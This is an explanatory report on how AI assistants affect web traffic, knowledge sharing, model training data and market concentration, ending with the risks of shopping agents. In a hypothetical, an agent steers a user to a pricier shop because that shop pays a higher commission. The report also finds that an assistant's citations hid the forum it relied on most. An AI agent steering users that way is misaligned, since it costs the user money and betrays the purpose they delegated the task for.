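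AI answers can increase reading. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that the Washington Post ran in autumn 2024 with 37,561 readers who searched its archive. Some saw an AI answer with links above the usual results. They opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they read about 6% more articles in total. Every extra search on the newspaper's own site was another chance to read one of its articles. Google's users did not search more often when they saw Overviews, and even if they had, other sites might have got the clicks.

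### Wikipedia's missing visitors

Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this delay to compare about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. By the end of 2024, the English articles had lost about 5% of their search visits relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss came from American readers, their visits fell by 12% to 14%. Google disputes the measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

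The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that Wikipedia's total loss of visits is larger, at 23% between 2022 and 2025, or more than 1.1 billion visits a month. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views fell about 8% in 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, but it had changed how it distinguishes people from bots.

An essay in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, attributes the decline mainly to younger people who scroll through social media instead of searching, and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". Almost all of the lost visits used to come through search engines, according to *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a white paper commissioned by the Swiss Wikimedia association. This fits both explanations, because people who scroll instead of searching don't arrive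 through search engines either. But young people's changing habits can't easily explain why English articles lost more visits than German ones within a few months. Overviews probably caused part of the decline, and social media and chatbots may account for much of the rest.

It is much less clear whether fewer readers mean fewer editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lyu and colleagues (2025), which found that articles resembling what ChatGPT writes lost readers after its release, but found weaker evidence that they also lost edits. Reddit even seems to have benefited from Overviews, which often link to it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which found that more people commented in Reddit communities after exposure to Overviews.

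### The forum that ran out of questions

Programmers have nearly stopped asking one another questions on Stack Overflow. They posted about 1.34 million questions in 2022, 109,000 in 2025 and 12,322 in the first seven months of 2026. PPC Land reports that they posted 1,442 in July 2026, down from a monthly peak of 207,204 in March 2014.

Activity on Stack Overflow was already falling slowly before ChatGPT's release, from about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Newcomers had complained about hostile moderators for years, which can explain the slow decline but not the sudden drop of another 20,000 posts a week in the six months after the release. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users could not officially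 get ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was still little help. Relative to these sites, Stack Overflow lost 25% of its activity in six months.

Easy questions declined first. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified a sample of questions about Python programming. By late 2025, the share of basic questions had fallen from 33% to 7%, and the share of advanced questions had risen from 15% to 54%. The researchers conclude that complex knowledge persists, but this is true only of its share of questions. If the sample's percentages apply to the whole site, users asked about 16,700 advanced questions a month in 2022 and about 1,800 in December 2025, a drop of almost 90%.

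Much of this is no loss. Programmers now get an answer in seconds, and another question about how to reverse a list would have added nothing. The loss is greatest for new tools, which no earlier answer covers. A programmer may solve such a problem in a private chat, but the next person with the same problem won't find the solution on the web. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that the assistant's developer may learn from the chat, while its competitors can't.

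### The cost of crawlers

AI companies collect text with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. Search engines have always used crawlers too, but they used to send sites more visitors in return. Google fetched 2 pages for each visitor it sent to publishers in 2020, 6 in 2024 and 18 by mid-2025, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare that Tarkowski and Valdelli cite. Crawlers and other bots made more than 88 billion page views on Wikipedia in 2025 (Pew Research Center). That is about 240 million a day, nearly half of the 508 million daily views Wikipedia averaged over the past decade.

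A crawler's visit often costs a site more than a person's. Sites keep copies of popular pages ready to send, but crawlers also request pages that nobody has opened for years, which take the servers more work to deliver. The Wikimedia Foundation said in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic.

Small sites have the most trouble paying for crawler traffic. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost it more than $5,000. In a 2025 survey by the GLAM-E Lab, 39 of 43 museums, libraries and archives had noticed a recent rise in traffic, and most of those 39 blamed AI bots. Institutions with a problem were probably more likely to respond, however. A site can block crawlers, but if reliable sites do so, assistants have fewer reliable sources to counter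 propaganda.

### Training on a model's own output

As people write less and AI writes more, models may increasingly learn from the output of other models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that repeating this many times can ruin a model, a process they call model collapse.

When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare cases disappear first. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 documents, of which 100 mention the flu and one mentions a rare disease. It then writes 1,000 new documents with the same frequencies on average, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them mentions the rare disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one in the chain can learn about the disease. If the disease is still mentioned, it runs a similar risk in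 the next round, while the flu is practically certain to survive any single round.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

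The damage is greatest when developers throw the human text away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked this out for a simple statistical model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). If each generation's data replace the previous data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the original error. If developers add the new data to the old, the error is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times the original,

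however many generations follow. Each new batch is a smaller part of the growing pool, so it adds less and less error. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models. Adding human data does not remove every problem, though. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow.

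In practice, developers generate training text deliberately and discard what fails a check, such as a program that doesn't run. Microsoft trained its small model Phi-4 (2024) mostly on synthetic text. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, the larger model that helped produce this text, on tests of science and mathematics, but scored only 3% on a test of obscure facts, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. Small models hold fewer facts in any case, but the contrast makes sense, because training on synthetic text can improve a model's reasoning but can't teach it what happened in a town last week. A shortage of new human reporting is therefore a more serious danger than model collapse.

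### Economic models of knowledge collapse

Shared knowledge could also shrink because people stop looking for it. In Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), simulated people choose between a source that covers the full range of knowledge and an AI that leaves out anything unusual. When the AI was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when the two sources cost the same. The result depends on the assumption that AI omits unusual knowledge, and the collapse is smaller when the simulated people learn faster that such knowledge is valuable.

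*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that people produce shared knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. For example, tomato growers who work out why their plants are dying learn about their own plot and about tomatoes in general, and they can pass the general knowledge on. If an AI agent gives growers good advice about each plot, they no longer have that reason to investigate.

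In an invented example, a grower's harvest is general knowledge multiplied by knowledge of the plot. General knowledge starts at 1. Growers who investigate their own plot reach 0.6 in knowledge of it, while an agent reaches 0.9, so the agent raises the harvest from 0.6 to 0.9. But if everybody stops investigating and a tenth of general knowledge goes out of date every year, the harvest after four years is 0.9 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.59, slightly less than it was without agents. A grower who went back to investigating alone would do even worse, harvesting 0.6 times the remaining general knowledge instead of 0.9 times, so the growers are in a social dilemma.

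Acemoglu and colleagues prove that general knowledge can eventually vanish if agents are accurate enough and people are quick enough to reduce their own effort. Beyond a certain point, more accurate agents leave people worse off. According to a summary by MIT's Stone Center, the best policy in the model is a temporary ban on such agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

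A cap on accuracy would be a drastic response to an untested model. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how readily people reduce their effort, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for leaving out overlapping generations, in which older people pass on what they know. Stack Overflow fits the part of the model in which people stop sharing, but programmers still publish code and manuals that assistants can read.

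Some of the same economists also modelled monoculture, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In their model, replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one makes people learn less about at least one subject.

### Who could pay for new knowledge

Some publishers sell AI companies the right to use their text. Reddit is one of the most successful, but PPC Land reports that it earned $36 million from data licences in a quarter when it earned $549 million from advertising. At that ratio, licensing could not sustain a site that lost most of its visitors. Google is also testing payments to publishers and ways for them to opt out of its AI features (Abu-Fadel, 2026, in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out would bring back many readers, because Google can still show a summary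 based on other sites. They also expect large publishers to get licensing deals more easily than small ones, which have little bargaining power.

Licensing is a poor fit for sources written by volunteers. Anyone can already reuse text from Wikipedia or Stack Overflow under their open licences. The Wikimedia Foundation sells companies a more convenient data service, and this can pay for servers. But the money doesn't go to the people who write the articles, many of whom write because they want people to read their work.

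Cloudflare introduced pay per crawl in July 2025, which lets a site set a price for each page and block crawlers that don't pay. The fees could cover the cost of crawling, and could bring in significant money for pages that many assistants need repeatedly. They do little for a story that matters only to one town. Suppose a reporter spends a day on a planning dispute at a cost of $200, and each fetch earns one cent. Assistants would have to fetch the article 20,000 times to cover the cost, which is unlikely in a town of 5,000 people.

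AI can also produce new knowledge, which weakens the main assumption of the collapse models. This works best where someone can check the result without trusting the AI. An assistant can run a program to see whether it works, a proof checker can verify a proof, and a laboratory can test a predicted protein structure. An assistant that reads a new tool's source code and tries out a solution may not need a forum answer, though other people benefit only if somebody publishes it.

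Local reporting mostly lacks such a check. An assistant can summarise a council meeting if the council publishes a recording, but it can't verify a tenant's complaint about mould by reasoning alone. Somebody has to visit the flat, ask the landlord for a response and persuade the neighbours to talk. Local news was in trouble long before chatbots, and the United States lost more than a third of its newspapers between 2005 and 2024. Assistants take away some of the remaining readers. Licensing and crawling fees are unlikely to replace the lost income, so subscribers or public funding would have to pay for the reporting.

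## How concentrated the assistant market is, and what drives it

Three companies now have most of the world's assistant users, although their shares have shifted a great deal in less than two years. The number of companies affects publishers, who can bargain harder for payment if twenty AI companies need their articles than if three do. It also affects users, who can leave a poor assistant only if there is a good one to switch to.

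### Four layers

An assistant depends on a chain of suppliers, and some parts of the chain have more competitors than others:

- *Chips and cloud.* Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and Amazon and Google also design chips of their own.
- *Models.* OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their models. Others, such as DeepSeek, publish models that anyone can run.
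- *Assistants.* ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot are among the best known.
- *Distribution.* Phones, browsers, office software and messaging apps put an assistant in front of people. Google controls Android, Microsoft controls Office, and Meta controls WhatsApp.

Suppose 20 assistants each had 5% of users. Users would have plenty of choice, but if all 20 assistants ran on one company's model, that company could raise costs for all of them, and they would share the model's errors. Real assistants overlap in this way to some extent. For example, Perplexity competes with Claude but also offers Anthropic's models.

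France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, concluded in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* that a company can enter the market much more cheaply by building an assistant on somebody else's model than by training its own. But the company then depends on its supplier, most of all when the model runs on the supplier's servers. Google is active at all four layers of the chain. The authority points out that OpenAI and Anthropic grew large without controlling the whole chain.

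### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²,

where each *s* is a firm's share in percentage points. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1% each score 100. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share.

The analytics company Sensor Tower (2026) estimates how many different people use each assistant in an app or on the web. ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in March 2026. By late May it was 46.4%, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Loses Majority AI Assistant Market Share* (2026). These three contribute

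46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² ≈ 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026 points.

If none of the other assistants is larger than Claude, they can add at most 134 points. An index of 3,026 corresponds to a market of 3.3 equal firms.

In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. ChatGPT's share alone puts the market above that, however small its competitors are. Three firms that shared 84% of the market equally would contribute 3 × 28² = 2,352 points, which is also above 1,800 but below the 2,500 threshold in the agencies' 2010 guidelines. The threshold is a convention for deciding which mergers to examine more closely, and it is not illegal for a company to be in a market above it.

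The Autorité de la concurrence gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a combined share of "more than 84%" of the world market in May 2026. This figure comes from Sensor Tower, so it does not independently confirm the three Sensor Tower shares above, which add up to 84.4%.

### Why the measures disagree

ChatGPT's share of users can fall without anybody leaving it. If 100 people all use ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT still has every user, but it now has 100 of 150 user accounts, or 67%. The HHI falls from 10,000 to about 5,560.

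Sensor Tower probably calculates each assistant's share from the sum of all the assistants' users, which counts some people more than once. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives more than 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by the assistant's share gives the same total of about 2.4 billion. Fortune (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Apptopia in which one in five AI users had more than one app.

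Measures of how much people use each assistant make ChatGPT look more dominant. The table compares three estimates. The HHI for sessions is a minimum because it counts only ChatGPT's share.

| What the estimate counts | Month in 2026 | ChatGPT's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of apps and websites | May | 46.4% | 3,030 to 3,160 |
| Web visits to seven assistants | October | 56.6% | 3,970 |
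| App and web sessions with six chatbots | September | over 81% | at least 6,560 |

The web visit figures are Similarweb estimates from *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a monthly overview by the marketing agency Momentic. The session figure is an estimate by the firm Graphite, from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

Graphite counted about 61 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, while Similarweb counted about 6 billion visits to ChatGPT's website. If a session is roughly equivalent to a visit, about 90% of ChatGPT's use happens in its app, which web data don't cover. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) estimates that ChatGPT's users also spend more time with it, averaging about 215 minutes a month, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these averages by the number of users would give ChatGPT 71% of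 the time people spend with the three assistants, though it has only 55% of their users.

The web data also leave out Meta AI inside Meta's own apps, most use of Copilot inside Windows and Office, and large Chinese assistants such as Doubao. These omissions make the market look more concentrated than it is.

No single number settles the matter, then, as Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* also acknowledges. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, looks at four measures that a competition authority might use for models:

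- *Revenue* shows what customers pay, but a free service with a hundred million users may have almost none.
- *Tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write, show how much work a model does. But an agent can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens on a job as a simple question needs, so a few thousand programmers can outweigh millions of people who ask for recipes.
- *Downloads* exist only for models that people can download. A company might download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a student downloads ten and never opens them.
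- *Web traffic* misses apps and any model that runs inside another company's product.

Share of usage and share of revenue can differ widely for the same models. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report in which open models process 20% of tokens but earn only 4% of revenue. Open models therefore earn about a sixth as much per token as closed models.

Competition authorities normally define a market, calculate market shares, and then ask whether any company has too much power. Thomas argues that this doesn't work when nobody has comparable data for the whole market. Authorities then have to study competition more directly, and Thomas especially recommends surveys. For example, authorities could ask people what they would do if their assistant became 10% more expensive.

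### How a large fixed cost limits the number of firms

Developing a leading model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. In an invented market, a billion people each use one assistant. Every user brings in $30 a year and costs $10 to serve, and a company has to spend $5 billion a year on new models to keep up. All the companies together have $20 billion a year left after serving users, so at most four equal companies can break even. In general, the maximum is

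*n* = *Mm*/*F*,

where *M* is the number of users, *m* is what each one brings in beyond the cost of serving them, and *F* is the fixed cost of one company. If competition pushed the revenue per user down to $20, *m* would fall from $20 to $10 and only two companies could survive.

With unequal shares, small companies are in trouble sooner. The next table uses Sensor Tower's shares in the same invented market.

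| Share of users | Total cost per user | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4% | $20.78 | $4.3 billion |
| 27.7% | $28.05 | $0.5 billion |
| 10.3% | $58.54 | −$2.9 billion |

The smallest of these companies would have to earn almost twice as much per user as the others, for example by selling to businesses, or find investors who expect it to grow.

A bigger market does not necessarily have room for more companies. If the number of users doubled and *F* stayed the same, eight companies could break even. But each company might use the extra money to train a better model, and once all of them spent $10 billion a year, the limit would be four again. The economist John Sutton described this pattern in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), mostly using examples of food companies that compete through advertising.

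Unlike the cost of training, the cost of answering requests grows with use. In the table, the smallest company's total cost per user is almost three times the largest's. If serving a user cost $100 a year instead of $10, it would be only a third higher. The Autorité de la concurrence notes that running an assistant can cost far more in total than training its model, and that agents add to this. As people move from asking questions to delegating jobs, the fixed cost of training may therefore become less of an obstacle for small companies, and getting enough chips may become a bigger one.

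OpenAI's Stargate project, with SoftBank and Oracle, plans to invest $500 billion in computing over four years. Only a few companies can pay for computing on that scale. The economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect the market to become concentrated for similar reasons. They argue that a newcomer with a good idea still needs specialised infrastructure and skills, and that established firms can ration access to them.

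### What protects the leaders

**Data from use.** Developers can see which answers people accept, rephrase or complain about, and use this to improve the assistant, which may then attract more users. According to the Autorité, this advantage is greatest for general-purpose assistants and those that answer questions about the news, where owning a search engine also helps. In professional work, a customer's internal documents may make up for having less of this data.

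This advantage has not been decisive so far. In October 2025, ChatGPT had about 32 times as many web visits as Claude and presumably far more data from users. A year later, it had fewer than five times as many visits.

A **switching cost** is what a user loses by moving to another provider. Suppose a user would need three hours, which they value at £60, to reconnect their email and calendar and teach a new assistant their preferences. If the new assistant is worth £2 a month more to them, the move takes two and a half years to pay off. A user who expects the old assistant to catch up within a few months will stay.

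Users can evidently leave a chatbot easily if they are annoyed enough, and many did in March 2026. After OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one, removals of the ChatGPT app peaked at roughly 200% above their average, according to Huang. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and its web visits that month were more than double February's.

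Personal agents may be harder to leave. In March, Muse did not exist yet, and few people had an assistant with access to their email, calendar and payment card. The Autorité warns that an agent's stored history makes it hard to switch, and that the data-transfer tools some developers offer do not solve the problem.

**Default placement.** People often use the assistant that is already on their phone. Gemini is part of Android, and Huang credits this integration and Google's other services with helping it grow. Its share of web visits rose from 5.6% in February 2025 to 28.6% in June 2026, but then fell for four months in a row, to 24.7%, so default placement does not guarantee growth.

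Copilot's case is harder to judge because most people use it inside Microsoft's own software, where Similarweb cannot count them. Its website gets only 0.7% of visits, even though Microsoft can promote it to everyone who uses Windows.

**Ties with cloud firms.** Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic. Young companies get money and computing power from such deals, but some of their investors are also their competitors. The HHI treats these companies as fully separate. If Google and Anthropic were one firm, the index would rise by

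(27.7 + 10.3)² − 27.7² − 10.3² = 2 × 27.7 × 10.3 ≈ 571 points.

A minority stake gives much less control than a merger, so the right adjustment is between 0 and 571. Anthropic also sells its models through the clouds of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which makes it less dependent on any one of them.

### What helps challengers

#### Frequent changes of leader

The lead on a well-known ranking of models for programming changed hands 13 times in 22 months, according to a study for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association of technology companies (Jones, 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*). In 2025 alone, 28 firms released more than 90 models.

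The ranking shows that no developer has been able to keep its technical advances to itself for long. But being best for seven weeks is worth little if users don't switch, and two companies taking turns at the top could also produce 13 changes.

Shares of users have changed more slowly than rankings, but still quickly. The table gives percentages of web visits to the seven assistants that Momentic tracks. The HHI is calculated from Momentic's figures for all seven.

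| | February 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 5.6% | 14.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| HHI | 6,040 | 5,580 | 3,970 |

ChatGPT's visits fell by only 2% between October 2025 and October 2026, but it lost share because visits to all seven assistants together rose by 27%. The decline was not steady, as its share was lower in May 2026 (53.7%) than in October 2026.

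#### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that others can run it on their own computers. Building on such a model greatly reduces the fixed cost of entering the market. In the invented example, a company that adapted an open model for $50 million a year would need only 0.25% of users to break even, while a company that trained its own would need 25%.

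Open models also limit what companies can charge for closed ones, because a business that finds its supplier too expensive can run an open model instead. According to Mozilla's report, open models are within 3% of closed ones on some measures of coding.

Most of the competition among open models now comes from China. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calculated the HHI and other measures from downloads of 851,000 models. It found that the combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI had fallen steeply since 2022, while independent developers, and later Chinese companies, gained share. The leading open models also keep changing. In *Competition is a discovery procedure*, Tunguz describes how DeepSeek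 lost its early lead to MiniMax and Kimi, before new releases from several companies, including DeepSeek, changed the order again.

Some developers have adopted open-weight models quickly. Vercel runs a gateway, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. Open-weight models handled about 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, which warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Developers choose a gateway partly because it makes switching models easy, so these customers probably switch more than most.

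The weak point of open models is their funding. If they earn only 4% of revenue, a company has to pay for their training out of other income, and it can stop publishing the weights at any time. The models already published would remain available but would soon be out of date.

#### Using several assistants

Someone who already uses two assistants can shift questions from one to the other with almost no effort. Companies are much more likely than individuals to use more than one. Jones reports that 78% of companies use at least two model families and 59% use at least three, while only one in five people in Apptopia's data had several apps. Competition may therefore protect business customers better than it protects individuals.

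#### Falling prices

Using a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and $0.40 at the end of 2025, according to Jones. New small models are cheaper still. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens at launch.

Even a monopolist normally lowers its price when its costs fall, so cheaper tokens alone do not prove that competition is strong. A company may also charge little while its customers can easily leave, then raise its price once they can't. The gap between price and cost would be better evidence.

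Bills can rise even when tokens get cheaper, because agents use so many of them. The Autorité cites a study in which an answer cost 4 cents in 2023, while a complex job that an agent organises costs an average of $1.20 in 2026. That is 30 times as much, though the agent also does far more work.

Fewer than one in ten ChatGPT users pay for a subscription, so most would notice weak competition in ways other than price, such as more advertisements or tighter limits on use.

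### Concentration now and competition later

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. In a 2024 paper, they still saw strong technological and economic reasons to worry about competition.

CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), the study that Jones summarises, makes the opposite case. The consultancy RBB Economics wrote it for CCIA, whose members include large technology companies with an interest in avoiding new rules. RBB finds the evidence "consistent with effective competition" and prefers vigilance to broad regulation in advance.

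So far, the market has not moved toward monopoly. ChatGPT had a long head start, the most users and the best-known name, yet two competitors took a large share of the market from it. One of them, Anthropic, had no phone operating system or search engine to promote its assistant through. In *Contested Ground*, a survey-based study, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) examined whether the market would stay competitive. In a summary of their work, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard suggests that newcomers may be able to challenge the leaders for longer than they could in the "Web 2.0" era, when social networks became established.

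But CCIA's strongest figures mostly concern developers and businesses, so they are weak evidence about the assistants that ordinary people use. On one large gateway, the three biggest US developers' combined share of use fell from about 72% to 29% in a year. Start-ups earned 63% of the revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36% the year before, but many applications run on models from the same few developers.

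In that part of the market, the leading assistants have changed, but their combined share has barely fallen. The three most visited of the seven assistants in Momentic's data had 94% of visits in February 2025 and 93% in October 2026, although Claude had replaced DeepSeek among them. Competition between three large firms can still be fierce, and it is much better for users than a monopoly. But it does little to help much smaller companies, and it could weaken quickly if one of the three left the market or bought another.

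The same facts have led to opposite advice about when to intervene. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends targeted measures soon, because waiting could let large technology firms entrench themselves. cep's *Competition in Generative AI*, from a European think tank, says that competition investigations take three to five years and that companies' positions can reverse several times in that time. It suggests monthly assessments of the market and faster reviews of large AI partnerships. DeepSeek, for example, was in second place in February 2025, and its share of visits has since fallen from 12.1% to 3.5%. A three-year investigation that began that month would still have more than a year to run.

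## What a dominant assistant provider could do to sellers, publishers and users

A company that served most assistant users could raise its prices or let its service get worse. It could also influence which shops its users buy from and which newspapers they read. Nobody has yet shown that a provider of AI assistants steers purchases for its own profit, but Google has used its search engine to do this. Agents that buy for their users would make steering more profitable and harder to notice.

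### From a list of results to a single choice

In an invented example, 1,000 people want a kettle, and a shop earns £10 on each sale. On a search page with ten shops, the top one gets 300 buyers and the fifth gets 50, so moving from fifth place to first is worth 250 sales, or £2,500. If all 1,000 people use the same agent and it picks one shop for everyone, that shop earns £10,000 and the other nine earn nothing. Shops would pay far more to be the agent's choice than to be at the top of the page.

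Buyers are also less likely to notice steering by an agent than by a search page. After an agent buys a kettle, the buyer sees only a receipt and not the cheaper offers that a search page might have shown.

Most assistants are still between these two cases. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, an assistant usually answers a shopping question with a short list of products, typically at least three, and shows more only if the user asks. Search engines have a similar power, since few people look at the second page of results. A short list saves users time. One provider told the authority that small shops can appear in it as easily as large ones if they fit the request.

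The provider's power over a shop depends on how many customers it brings. In France, assistants account for less than 5% of the traffic to online shops, but some companies told the authority that the share could approach 25% by 2030. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 vacuum cleaners a year, earns £30 on each and has fixed costs of £25,000, which leaves a profit of £5,000. Losing 5% of its sales would cost it £1,500, so it could refuse a provider's terms. Losing 25% would cost it £7,500, more than its whole profit, and put it out of business unless enough of those customers found the shop some other way.

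A provider can have this power without dominating the market. If each person uses only one assistant, each provider is the only route to its users, so sellers have to deal with every provider. Mark Armstrong called this a "competitive bottleneck" in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006). Providers then compete for users, perhaps with low prices partly funded by sellers' fees, but have little reason to compete for sellers. More competition between assistants would therefore protect users more than it protects sellers.

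### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Anna asks her agent to replace her broken vacuum cleaner for about £200.

The agent first needs to reach some shops. OpenAI and Google have each developed a protocol, a common technical standard that lets agents and shops exchange product details and complete a sale. Both protocols are open source, so a small shop doesn't need to build a separate connection for every agent. But whoever controls a protocol could later set terms that favour its own partners. A shop that doesn't use one may never appear in Anna's search.

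The agent then ranks what it finds. Online sellers told the authority that they don't understand how assistants do this, and one wanted a way to contest its ranking. Even an expert would have trouble identifying deliberate steering, because buying agents already have strong, unintended biases toward certain positions and badges.

Commissions from sellers give the provider a reason to steer users' purchases. Suppose one shop sells the cleaner for £200 and pays a 2% commission, while another sells it for £206 and pays 7%. If the agent chooses the second shop, Anna pays £6 more and the provider earns £10.42 more. To find out, she would have to compare the prices herself, which she had asked the agent to do.

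Commissions can also impose an externality on people without an assistant by raising the prices they pay. Suppose a shop needs to keep an average of £200 from each cleaner it sells and charges everyone the same price. If 5% of its sales come through agents that take a 10% commission, it has to charge about £201, and if 25% do, about £205.

A provider may also sell its own products, as Google does with YouTube Music, which it has built into Gemini. Such a provider could refuse to carry competing apps. The best evidence that a company might favour its own products comes from search. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own price comparison service prominently and pushing competing ones down the page. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

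After the sale, the shop knows what Anna bought, but only the provider knows what she asked for and which products she rejected. Shops told the authority that losing this information would make it harder for them to adapt to what customers want. The provider could use the information to improve its recommendations, sell advertising or develop products that compete with the shop's.

The choice may also affect later purchases. If Anna tells the agent to reorder filters every three months, it may keep buying the same ones without checking whether a cheaper brand has appeared. A seller that paid for the first sale would then get the later ones without paying again, and a new competitor would have trouble getting noticed.

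### What the French authority found

In its Opinion 26-A-05 of July 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence describes how assistants are turning into platforms. ChatGPT now contains small apps from companies such as Spotify and Booking.com. One respondent called the change incomplete because users still have to ask for an app by name. For products, ChatGPT already works more like a platform, since the model selects which seller to show.

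The opinion is advisory and does not find that any company broke the law. Many of the concerns it lists come from about 40 contributions to a public consultation, including some from online shops that would have to deal with agents. Agents that complete purchases were not yet available to the French public, so the authority could describe only their potential risks.

It did run an experiment on product recommendations. In May 2026, it asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 questions about electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels. For the 200 questions about electronics and appliances, it then asked for prices at French retailers. The table shows which sites each assistant consulted most often.

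| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 350 first questions | Reddit 306, Wikipedia 112, TechRadar 80 | YouTube 68, Cdiscount 66, Les Numériques 52 |
| 200 requests for prices | Reddit 171, Darty 68, Fnac 53, Wikipedia 53 | Idealo 174, Cdiscount 125, Fnac 99 |

ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 171 of the 200 requests for prices, or about 86%. The authority states 49% because it divided 171 by 350.

ChatGPT cited Reddit only twice in the whole experiment. Users who looked at its links would have seen shops and technology magazines, but not the forum it had consulted most. An assistant's citations are therefore a poor guide to what influenced its advice.

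OpenAI has had a licensing agreement with Reddit since 2024, which raises the question of whether business partners get special treatment. Providers told the authority that advertising cannot affect their answers, but the authority did not reach a similar conclusion about partnerships. A partnership alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Google also licenses Reddit's content and Reddit was not among Gemini's ten most consulted sites.

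Gemini showed little sign of favouring Google's own services. YouTube, which Google owns, came first for the initial questions, but was only two ahead of the French shop Cdiscount. For prices, Gemini used Idealo 87% of the time, although Idealo competes with Google's price comparison service.

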